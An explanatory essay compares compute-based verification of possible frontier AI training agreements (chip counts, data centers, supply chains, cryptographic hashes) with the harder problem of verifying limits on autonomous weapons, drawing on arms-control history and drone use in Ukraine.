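# Compute as a basis for verifying frontier AI agreements, compared with autonomous weapons

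## What verification requires, and what the two subjects of agreement are

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Arms control has mostly dealt with objects that a state can count from a distance or on a visit, such as warships and missiles. Two newer subjects of negotiation fit that pattern less well. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without a human choosing them. Governments have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. No treaty limits them yet, but researchers have drafted proposals. Many of these start from the observation that training such a model takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses, whereas a weapon's autonomy lies in its software.

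### Verification and physical markers

In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Congressional Research Service analyst Amy Woolf (2011) divides verification into five parts. The treaty text defines what each side may do, monitoring systems collect data, analysts interpret the data, political leaders decide whether it amounts to a violation, and their government chooses a response. Woolf treats the decision about whether a violation occurred as a political judgment because analysis always leaves some ambiguity. She writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable". During the 1970s, the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard that also covered minor violations, but its officials eventually defended their own treaties in much the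 same terms as before.

States gather the data in two ways. National technical means are satellites, radar, signals interception and other systems that a state operates from outside another state's territory, and would operate with or without a treaty. On-site inspection puts people or sensors inside that territory and requires the other state's consent. In their 1972 agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on national technical means alone, and promised not to interfere with each other's systems or hide forces from them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was the first to bring extensive inspections to both countries' soil. Under the START treaty of 1991, inspectors could arrive at short notice and check how many warheads a missile carried.

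Inspections are hard to agree on because an inspector can also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so without inspections some doubt would remain. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

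Negotiators can avoid much of this trouble if the forbidden thing has an observable marker, a physical feature that outsiders can detect and that distinguishes it from what the agreement permits. Long-range missiles acquired such a marker during the 1960s, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a missile freeze. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and its space program. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both kinds of site, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. Over the following years both militaries moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known pads above ground. By 1971 American intelligence could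 easily tell the two apart, and Washington stopped demanding inspections. The 1972 Interim Agreement then froze the number of land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles for five years (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)*, 2022).

Other scholars give more credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped with monitoring, but they point out that the 1971 intelligence estimate attributed the change to differences in the rockets and launch facilities. If they are right, the marker was a by-product of engineering decisions unrelated to arms control. States can also create such markers on purpose. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, as Woolf notes, bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles had to have "externally observable differences" from bombers that did not. By contrast, the Moscow Treaty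 of 2002 capped deployed warheads without an agreed definition of which warheads counted, so each side declared its own number and neither could check the other's.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe propose that two properties explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others, when nearly all have both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical characteristics, whether military and civilian development follow the same path, how users deploy the technology, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which depends on its range of uses and what each additional unit costs.

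Low distinguishability means a state needs more monitoring before it can trust the other side. High integration means each act of monitoring reveals more, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing also sees parts of many others. Vaynman and Volpe derive four situations from these two properties.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreement needs intrusive inspection, which states can tolerate (nuclear technology) |
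| **High integration** | Agreement possible if monitoring stays remote or restricted (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone": states need inspection and cannot accept it (cyber weapons, space systems after 1970) |

Nuclear technology shows why the second property matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and nobody can tell the difference from outside. States still let international inspectors in, because a visit to an enrichment plant reveals little about the country's army or the rest of its industry. Anti-satellite weapons are also hard to tell apart from civilian technology, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. But inspections would have revealed more, because by the 1980s satellites served both conventional forces and commercial users. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive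 ban was impossible to verify and that the inspections it would require might disclose too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The data set behind the theory covers 24 technologies, some split by period to make 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of these cases as strong support and none as contrary evidence. That is a good record, but they graded the cases themselves, although they used a published codebook, and the most favorable cell of the table contains only two cases. They also do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

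They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of its use are hidden in source code and states will fear what they might reveal by disclosing their algorithms. But this forecast concerns AI as software. Their data set excludes anything that can only be a component of a weapon, and they give the microprocessor as an example, so they have not tested the theory on chips. They do say that most of the excluded technologies would probably count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, which is discouraging for limits on chips, but they add that states have had little reason to limit such technologies so far.

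### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the CCW consists of a framework of general provisions and five protocols that prohibit or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. By July 2023, 126 states had joined. Any of them may propose a further protocol, and the protocol on blinding lasers banned those weapons before anyone had used them, which is why campaigners saw the CCW as a natural place to regulate autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. Its mandate, reproduced in the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025), requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus.

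Consensus means that one objection can stop a proposal or disrupt procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes an annual meeting that had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. Varella writes for a campaign group openly critical of Russia's conduct. Under this rule, a government can block a protocol alone if it doubts, or claims to doubt, that it could check its rivals' compliance. After more than a decade, the parties have no protocol on autonomous weapons, and the news outlet Anews reported that their November 2026 review conference gave the experts two more years.

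### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. In the first stage, the developer runs a piece of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of words, then usually trains the model further on tasks whose results a program or a person can score.

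All of this is arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two numbers of the kind computers use for fractions is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. A common rule of thumb for the text stage is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × words (or fragments of words) in the training text.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers use "compute" to mean both the number of operations and the capacity of chips to perform them.

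Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates from public evidence that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a developer has probably done a larger run since then without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

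An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At that speed, one H100 would take about 16,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. A hundred thousand of them running nonstop at that speed would take about two months, and longer in practice, because training rarely reaches even half of a chip's peak speed. Companies therefore mount chips in servers, connect thousands of servers with fast networks so that they can work on one model together, and house them in data centers that supply power and remove heat.

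In November 2026, the largest AI data center by electrical power was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the whole city of San Diego. That figure covers only the computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest site by computing capacity. The rankings differ because chips vary in how much they compute per watt. Analysts compare such sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

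Taken at face value, that capacity could complete the Grok 4 training run in about four days at peak speed, or closer to two weeks at realistic rates. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. As sites grow, there is less time to catch a forbidden run of a given size, and the capacity of the largest single site in Epoch AI's records has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

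Inference is running a trained model to answer users' requests. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces many answers, and the same chips can do both jobs. Developers also use compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides their compute use into research, training and inference. An agreement that limits only training must therefore deal with data centers that are also used for research and inference, which it allows.

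### Cryptographic hashes

Several proposals for checking AI training depend on records of what the chips did, and an inspector has to know whether anyone altered a record afterwards. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a fixed, public procedure computes from a record. With the widely used procedure SHA-256, the first eight characters of the code are, for two nearly identical records:

- hello → 2cf24dba
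- Hello → 185f8db3

A hash is a code computed from a digital record, and changing even one capital letter in the record produces a different code. It is practically impossible to recover a record from its hash except by guessing the record and testing the guess, so users add random characters to short records to make guessing harder. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a training log today and keep the log itself secret. If an inspector sees the log a year later and computes the same hash, nobody has changed the log since the hash was handed over, though a log that was false from the start would also pass this test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests cryptographic audit trails as a starting point, because checks built into the chips would take some years to develop and install.

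### Whether compute is a marker

An agreement on frontier AI could limit many things. In Daley's example, the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a fixed amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Vaynman and Volpe's question about military and civilian use does not quite fit this agreement, because runs above and below the threshold may both be commercial. Nor does it quite fit autonomous weapons, because they and remotely operated weapons, whose every attack a human operator orders, are both military. In both cases, it still matters whether an outsider can tell what is permitted from what is forbidden, and what the outsider learns by trying.

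Daley puts frontier training somewhere between the missile silo and the biotechnology plant. A training cluster is a large industrial installation that draws a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. Even a good marker would not make the parties want an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates the desirability of arms control from its feasibility, which includes the ability to verify.

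Within those limits, the question is whether compute supplies the marker that weapon autonomy has lacked. States would have to find the relevant chips and check what they are doing. A limit on compute would also have to keep matching what models can do as training methods improve, and developers would have to be unable to evade it by spreading a training run over many small sites.

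## Why an autonomous weapon looks like a remotely operated one

To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, an inspector at a drone base would have to find a feature that those weapons have and remotely operated ones lack. Mark Gubrud and the physicist Jürgen Altmann looked for one for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want such a ban. Their 2013 paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concluded that inspectors could not confirm compliance before an attack and would have to check afterwards. The war in Ukraine has since tested much of their argument.

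### Inspection before use

An inspector would start with the outside of the weapon. Both types of drone need a camera, either for an operator to see the target or for software to find it. The airframe depends on range and payload, not on whether a person or software chooses the target. Both types will usually have a radio, because the owner of an autonomous drone may still want to receive its pictures or call it back.

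The processor inside looks more promising, since recognising a tank in a video takes more computing than sending the video to an operator. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes searching for AI chips as a first check. Mittelsteadt expects large, expensive autonomous systems to need such chips to react fast enough, but warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip doesn't prove a weapon is autonomous either, because a remotely operated drone may use one to navigate when the enemy jams satellite signals, or to keep a target in view.

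That leaves the software. Under US military policy, a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track, identify and rank targets by itself as long as a human operator selects the ones to attack. In outline, its program could run as follows:

1. Search the camera image for objects that resemble targets.
2. Rank them.
3. Show them to the operator.
4. Wait for the operator's approval.
5. Attack.

Without steps 3 and 4, the same program runs an autonomous weapon. Converting a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one could therefore be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", as Gubrud and Altmann put it.

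Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target, seems to have a switch of this kind for the last part of its flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an interview with a Lancet operator who describes turning on a feature called "Ira", which takes over guidance during the final approach. The operator has already picked the target, so the feature does not make the Lancet an autonomous weapon, but turning it on changes nothing on the outside of the drone.

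Altmann (2024) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that the inspector would have to read the code, which armed forces would regard as much too intrusive. An enemy could learn from the code how the weapon recognises its targets, and so how to hide from it. Ukraine already encrypts the AI software on its drones because an adversary can copy the hardware within weeks, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

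Full access to the software might not be enough. Much of a target-recognition program consists of numbers set by training, and Mittelsteadt notes that even talented engineers may be unable to interpret such software. The inspector would also have to show that nothing in the program allows an attack without approval, which Gubrud and Altmann call "virtually impossible".

Even if an inspector verified a weapon's software, the owner could load a changed version as soon as the inspector left. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that this is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. They suggest either putting a device on the weapon that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes, or having the manufacturer build the permitted program permanently into the hardware. The device could cause a false alarm if a state made a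 routine update on the eve of a conflict. Permanent software would burden any force that fights as Ukraine does, because its developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy improves its decoys and camouflage.

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, similarly concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann). It also recommended that the United States look for technical means of verifying future agreements, so it did not regard the problem as permanent.

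Gubrud and Altmann saw one chance to catch a violation early, because they expected a powerful autonomous weapon to need so much testing under its own control that a state would find the tests difficult to hide. This may still be true of large combat aircraft, but it looks doubtful for small drones. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built Russia's Molniya strike drone in garage workshops, and Bondar notes that Russia is willing to use experimental systems in combat, where a test would be hard to tell from an ordinary attack.

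### Why the chips do not help

The AI in a drone does not need the thousands of chips that train a frontier model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of US policies that treat compute as a measure of danger, cites Ukraine's use of models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orins, compact computers that fit on a drone. Gupta and Reddie rate a Jetson Orin as roughly one fourteenth as powerful as an H200, one of Nvidia's data center chips.

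They write that Ukraine is deploying such models "at scale", citing a March 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine, but that study is more cautious. It describes Jetson Orins on the Vector, a reconnaissance drone whose target-recognition software was still under development. It also reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the roughly 2 million drones the country built that year. Both sources agree that the models are small, which matters more here than how many Ukraine had bought.

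The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module the size of a bar of soap, with a small computer and a camera, that manufacturers can fit to ordinary quadcopters. According to the CSIS study, it can recognise infantry, trucks and tanks and lock on to them from a kilometer away. The company's goal is a system that flies, finds targets and attacks them on its own. If it succeeds with the same module, the autonomous version will differ only in software from the one that armies already use.

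Training such a model takes very little compute as well. Gupta and Reddie do not give a figure, but a rough calculation shows the scale. Assume that a small model needs 10 billion operations to process one image, that training takes three times as many because it also adjusts the parameters, and that the developer runs 100,000 images through the model 300 times. The total is

10¹⁰ × 3 × 100,000 × 300 ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP.

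A single H100 could do this in about 15 minutes at peak speed. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 500 million times more. The assumptions are only illustrative, but even if the run needed a thousand times more compute, one H100 could finish it in about twelve days. Satellites could not detect the electricity use, and a compute threshold low enough to cover the run would also cover a great deal of university research.

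Pictures of the right targets may be harder to get than chips. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Anyone with such a dataset could train a model on an ordinary computer, and an outsider could not tell from the computer what it was for.

Bondar reports that by 2026 every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone had a cheap, simpler form of guidance. The operator picks a target on the screen and locks on. Software on the drone then follows the object by its contrast and movement and corrects the flight path, so the attack continues even if jamming cuts the radio link. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, and versions with better optics and a satellite link cost about $5,000, compared with an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly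 launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

The Molniya does not recognise targets, so a person still has to choose them. An autonomous version would need recognition software and perhaps a better processor, but its parts would probably still be ordinary. In Russian drones, Bondar counted 705 components that could support AI, mainly processors, memory and sensors. Most were commercial electronics with civilian uses, and more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions. Inspectors who counted such parts in a country would learn almost nothing about its weapons.

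### What a wider ban could have checked

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would have been much easier to verify, as Gubrud and Altmann pointed out in 2013. Whatever software a vehicle runs, inspectors can see whether it has room for a crew and whether it can carry weapons, because that requires bomb bays, attachment points under the wings or fuselage, or guns. Altmann suggests that they could check that these features are absent by visiting bases and watching military exercises, as European states did for conventional forces under a 1990 treaty.

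Lamberth and Scharre apply the same idea to swarms of small drones that attack people. A ban on only the "smart" ones would be difficult to verify, so states could ban all small armed drones. Several Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting or banning whole classes of missiles, including those with conventional warheads, because nobody could easily check which ones were nuclear.

The drawback is that states have to give up weapons they want to keep in order to control the ones that worry them. Altmann thinks it is now too late for this. Around 40 countries have armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up. Small drones have also made the physical feature less reliable. According to CSIS, a soldier can turn an ordinary quadcopter into a weapon by attaching an explosive charge. An inspector who finds a store of unarmed quadcopters therefore learns little about how soldiers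 will use them in a war.

### Checking the path to the trigger

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspection before use workable by narrowing it. A drone's software consists of many subsystems, such as navigation, communication, targeting and weapon release. Inspectors only need to know whether AI can give the order to fire, so they don't have to check every subsystem for AI.

Under this proposal, governments agree beforehand which of the drone's subsystems to open to inspectors. The one that releases the weapon becomes a "verification zone", whose code and wiring inspectors may examine. Most of the others become "quarantine zones", which stay closed and are assumed to contain AI. Inspectors then trace every connection through which a command could reach the weapon. The drone passes if all of these commands come from open subsystems and lead back to a human operator, and fails if any could come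 from a closed one.

To keep the tracing manageable, all commands would go through a "checkpoint", a short program that accepts them only from approved sources. It could, for example, let a closed navigation program send coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire from the same program.

This answers part of the argument against inspection, because nobody has to search the whole program for a hidden option. It could show before a war that no closed subsystem could fire the weapon on the day of the visit. To detect later changes, inspectors would keep a hash of the open code and compare it with a new one on their next visit. A state could still load forbidden software between visits and restore the approved version in time. Mittelsteadt therefore also suggests using one of two devices, neither of which exists yet for this purpose. One would compute the hash at intervals and transmit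 it to the inspectors. The other is a sensor that would pick up the faint radiation from the drone's electronics and detect changes in its pattern.

The inspected state would have to design its weapons so that the firing system is separate from the rest, keep secret technology out of the part open to inspectors, and accept some delay in commands and some risk that hackers will exploit what inspectors learn. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way and expects changes to come gradually, as states develop new weapons.

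The scheme also suits some weapons better than others. An aircraft that launches missiles has a separate firing system. But a Molniya or a Lancet attacks by flying into its target, so the program that steers it also carries out the attack. An inspector would have to examine its guidance software, the part that armed forces most want to protect.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what a weapon did rather than what it could do. The owner of a remotely operated weapon would keep a record of every attack and could not later change it without detection. Altmann developed the idea further in 2024.

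For example, at 14:03:20 an operator at a distant console selects a truck and orders a drone to fire a missile at it. The console has recorded the video on her screen, a view of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and the responsible commander. Her armed forces keep this recording. The console computes a hash of the part just before and including the order, and stores the hash with the time in a sealed device. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", as opposed to a black box, because its design is public.

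At 14:03:22 a second glass box, on the drone, registers the missile launch and stores the time and a hash of the drone's data. Immediately afterwards it receives the console's hash and time by radio and stores those too.

Inspectors from an international organisation later visit the base, check that both boxes work, and copy the hashes. They learn nothing about the attack from the hashes. Some months later, when the recording is no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation asks for it. It may have picked this attack at random or because it looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again, and if they match the ones it copied, nobody has changed the recording since. The order came two seconds before the launch, and the console's hash in the drone's box shows that the console and the drone were in contact.

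If the drone had fired by itself, its box would show a launch with no earlier order. The state could fake a recording afterwards, but its hash would not match any that the inspectors had copied.

A matching record is good evidence that someone at the console gave an order before the weapon fired, but weaker evidence that this person chose the target. A state could have its operators approve whatever the machine proposes, and the recording would show a genuine order every time. Gubrud and Altmann complain that the US definition of target selection leaves unclear whether an operator must mark each target or may just say "go". They want a treaty to require that the operator take an unmistakable action and that the commander have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. The video could at least expose the worst cases, such as an operator who approves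 ten targets in five seconds.

The scheme would be much less demanding for armed forces than opening their software. They would have to register all remotely operated weapons, install the boxes, admit inspectors, and hand over recordings when asked, probably within about a year of the attack. Altmann argues that they already routinely record such attacks and that the extra cost would be negligible compared with that of the weapons. This is plausible for a large missile-carrying drone, but much less so for a $300 Molniya, which Russia launches by the thousand.

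A weapon that destroys itself in the attack also destroys the box on board, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before impact and that the station compute both hashes. But Russia fitted the Molniya with its guidance so that it could finish an attack after jamming had cut the link. In that case, the station would have a record of the operator choosing the target but not of what the drone then hit. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still need work and that nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat.

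The boxes also provide no evidence about a weapon that a state never registered. For those weapons, inspectors would depend on outside clues, and Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a human and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could plausibly control. The check also comes months after the attack, so it cannot prevent a state from switching its whole force to autonomous operation on the first day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann considered their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but thought that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger ones.

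### Evidence from wreckage

Investigators can learn something about a weapon by taking apart its wreckage, without help from the state that used it. Both sides in Ukraine lose enormous numbers of drones, and anyone who recovers one can examine it. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that arms control for autonomous weapons should make more use of this evidence. What investigators can learn varies a good deal from one part of a wreck to another.

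| What investigators find | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | Nobody controlled the drone after launch, which Kallenborn regards as strong evidence of autonomy | A person may have set a fixed target or route before launch |
| A radio receiver | An operator could have controlled it | The drone may have attacked without waiting for a command |
| No AI chip | Kallenborn regards this as strong evidence against autonomy | A small drone may run AI on an ordinary processor, as Mittelsteadt warns |
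| An AI chip | The drone may have been able to choose targets | The chip may have served only for navigation or for following a target that a person chose |

Flight logs, images and software from the wreck can fill some of these gaps. But investigators may be unable to recover or read them, because military drones can have self-destruct mechanisms and strong encryption. Kallenborn does not expect forensics to settle every case and would combine it with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and the drones' behavior in flight. If hundreds of drones adapt together to events, it is unlikely that each has its own operator, although drones on preset routes can also look coordinated.

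A weapon's behavior often doesn't reveal whether a human or software is steering it. The maker of the Lancet says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and descriptions of the upgraded weapon suggest that AI guided the final approach. Bondar cast doubt on this by consulting Ukrainian specialists, who thought the flight path in the video looked more like the work of a human operator, though the video did not settle the question.

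The best example so far of what wreckage can reveal is another Russian drone, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, through which an operator could have reached them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The missing modem alone does not prove this, but Ukrainian analysts also found enough computing power on board to run recognition software, and observers reported that the drones chose targets independently and used visual markings to fly in groups.

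Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, so an international body would want to examine the drones itself. The summer drones may already have been choosing their own targets, but they carried a modem, so inspectors could not have ruled out a human operator from the hardware alone. They would have had to wait for the autumn models.

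## The case that compute gives AI agreements a physical basis

An inspector who takes a drone apart often cannot tell whether a person chooses its targets. Many researchers think an inspector looking for frontier AI would do better, because training a frontier model requires a very large amount of hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the fullest version of this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers need three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains data or algorithms can copy them at almost no cost because they are information, but compute comes from physical machines. The paper describes compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and is produced via an extremely concentrated supply chain".

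### The four properties

Compute is detectable because the data centers are so big. Sastry and colleagues mention a Microsoft data center in Iowa of the type OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Its power capacity was probably above 100 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of that class existed in 2023. An intelligence agency could check a list of that length, although a government might try to keep a site off it.

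Compute is excludable, which means that someone can keep others from using it. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own or rent chips, and whoever holds the chips can refuse access, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip busy with one user's work is also unavailable to everyone else. Information has neither property once it is public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

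Exclusion works only if the companies that rent out chips cooperate, and a developer refused in one country may find capacity in another. The United States already faces this problem with its export controls. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes new American restrictions on Chinese organizations that rent advanced processors in overseas data centers because they cannot buy them.

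Quantifiable means that inspectors can put a number on it. They can count chips, and each model of chip has a known top speed. If a site has 10,000 H100s and an inspector wants to know the most it could have done in 30 days, the calculation is

10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The inspector can work this out without seeing any code. Nobody can work out in the same way what a model will be able to do once it is trained, which is what governments actually worry about. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models.

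The last property is that very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, while data, algorithms and skilled people score low or medium on each. The ratings are their own judgments, but it is hard to think of another input that would score higher.

The UN board, a panel of scientists whose views are not necessarily those of the UN, gives the same four arguments in its June 2025 brief and adds a fifth, that frontier developers need compute. The compute used to train leading models had doubled about every six months for a decade. The other four arguments depend on the fifth, because counting chips would be pointless if developers could get the same result without them.

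Supporters also favor acting at the training stage because training happens once, in a place that is much easier to find than the computers that later run the model. A copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can steal it or its developer can publish it. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding every computer that runs it is then extremely difficult.

| Property | Frontier AI training | Weapon autonomy |
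|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Thousands of chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power | Software in a drone that can look the same as a remotely operated one |
| Excludable | The owner of the chips can refuse to let others use them | Anyone with a copy of the software can install it |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and calculate the most FLOP they could have performed | Autonomy has no unit, and a short change to a program can add it |
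| Concentrated supply | One company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips | Many companies make the processors, cameras and memory, mostly for civilian products |

None of this makes autonomous weapons easier to control. Sastry and colleagues write that governments will probably need other methods for small-scale uses of compute that pose major risks, such as specialised military AI.

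### From lithography machine to server

Making an AI chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not appear quickly.

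A second group of companies designs the circuits. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to figures from 2021 and 2023 that Sastry and colleagues cite. Nvidia has no factories for these chips, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order.

The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC had 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue, as measured by the research firm TrendForce, while Samsung was second with 5.9 percent. Orders for AI servers kept TSMC's most advanced established production lines full. These shares include chips for phones, cars and laptops, so the UN board's figure of about 90 percent for the most advanced AI chips is more relevant to an agreement, though it is a year older.

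An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports that Samsung had 38 percent of the DRAM market, SK hynix 29 percent and the American company Micron 21 percent. High-bandwidth memory is only part of that market, so the shares for AI memory may differ.

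Next, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory on a common base. TSMC also does this step, using a process called CoWoS. *대만 TSMC, 1분기 파운드리 점유율 73%…삼성전자는 7%* (권, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes the concentration of AI orders at TSMC to its strength in both advanced manufacturing and packaging. Finally, other companies mount the packaged chips in servers, often eight to a server, and ship them to data centers.

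An agreement could use this chain to keep count of data center AI chips. Inspectors at the packaging plants could record each chip's serial number, and owners could then report every sale and move until the chip is scrapped. Phones and laptops would not need to be tracked. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 data center AI chips made up less than one percent of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

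### China's own chips

The chip supply chain looks less useful for verification once China makes its own AI chips. China's largest foundry, SMIC, increased its share of contract chipmaking from 5.1 to 5.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026. But 聯合新聞網's *研調：台積電第2季晶圓代工市占72.5%創新高穩居龍頭 擴大和三星差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, attributes that growth to personal computers, memory and the supporting chips used alongside AI processors. The three largest Chinese foundries together had 8.5 percent, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 9 percent of the DRAM market.

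All of these figures mix AI chips with ordinary ones, so they show only that China's chip industry as a whole has not been catching up with TSMC. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own AI chips, but his government restricts chip sales to China and has an interest in believing that the policy works. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they could buy under American licenses, because they were trying to build their own. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think older methods could produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently.

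Chinese production would weaken some of the four properties more than others. A data center full of Chinese chips would draw at least as much power as one full of Nvidia's, and inspectors on site could count the chips just as easily. But no foreign company would know how many chips existed in total, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and their records, which only the Chinese government can grant. The United States could also no longer enforce an agreement by withholding chips.

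American export controls may be speeding this up. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls give China a reason to build a supply chain without American parts. Production inside China would also be concentrated, since SMIC accounts for nearly two thirds of the three foundries' combined share. If China joined an agreement and opened its factories, inspectors would have a second short supply chain to watch. If it stayed outside, a count based on TSMC's output would become less complete every year.

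### The comparison with uranium

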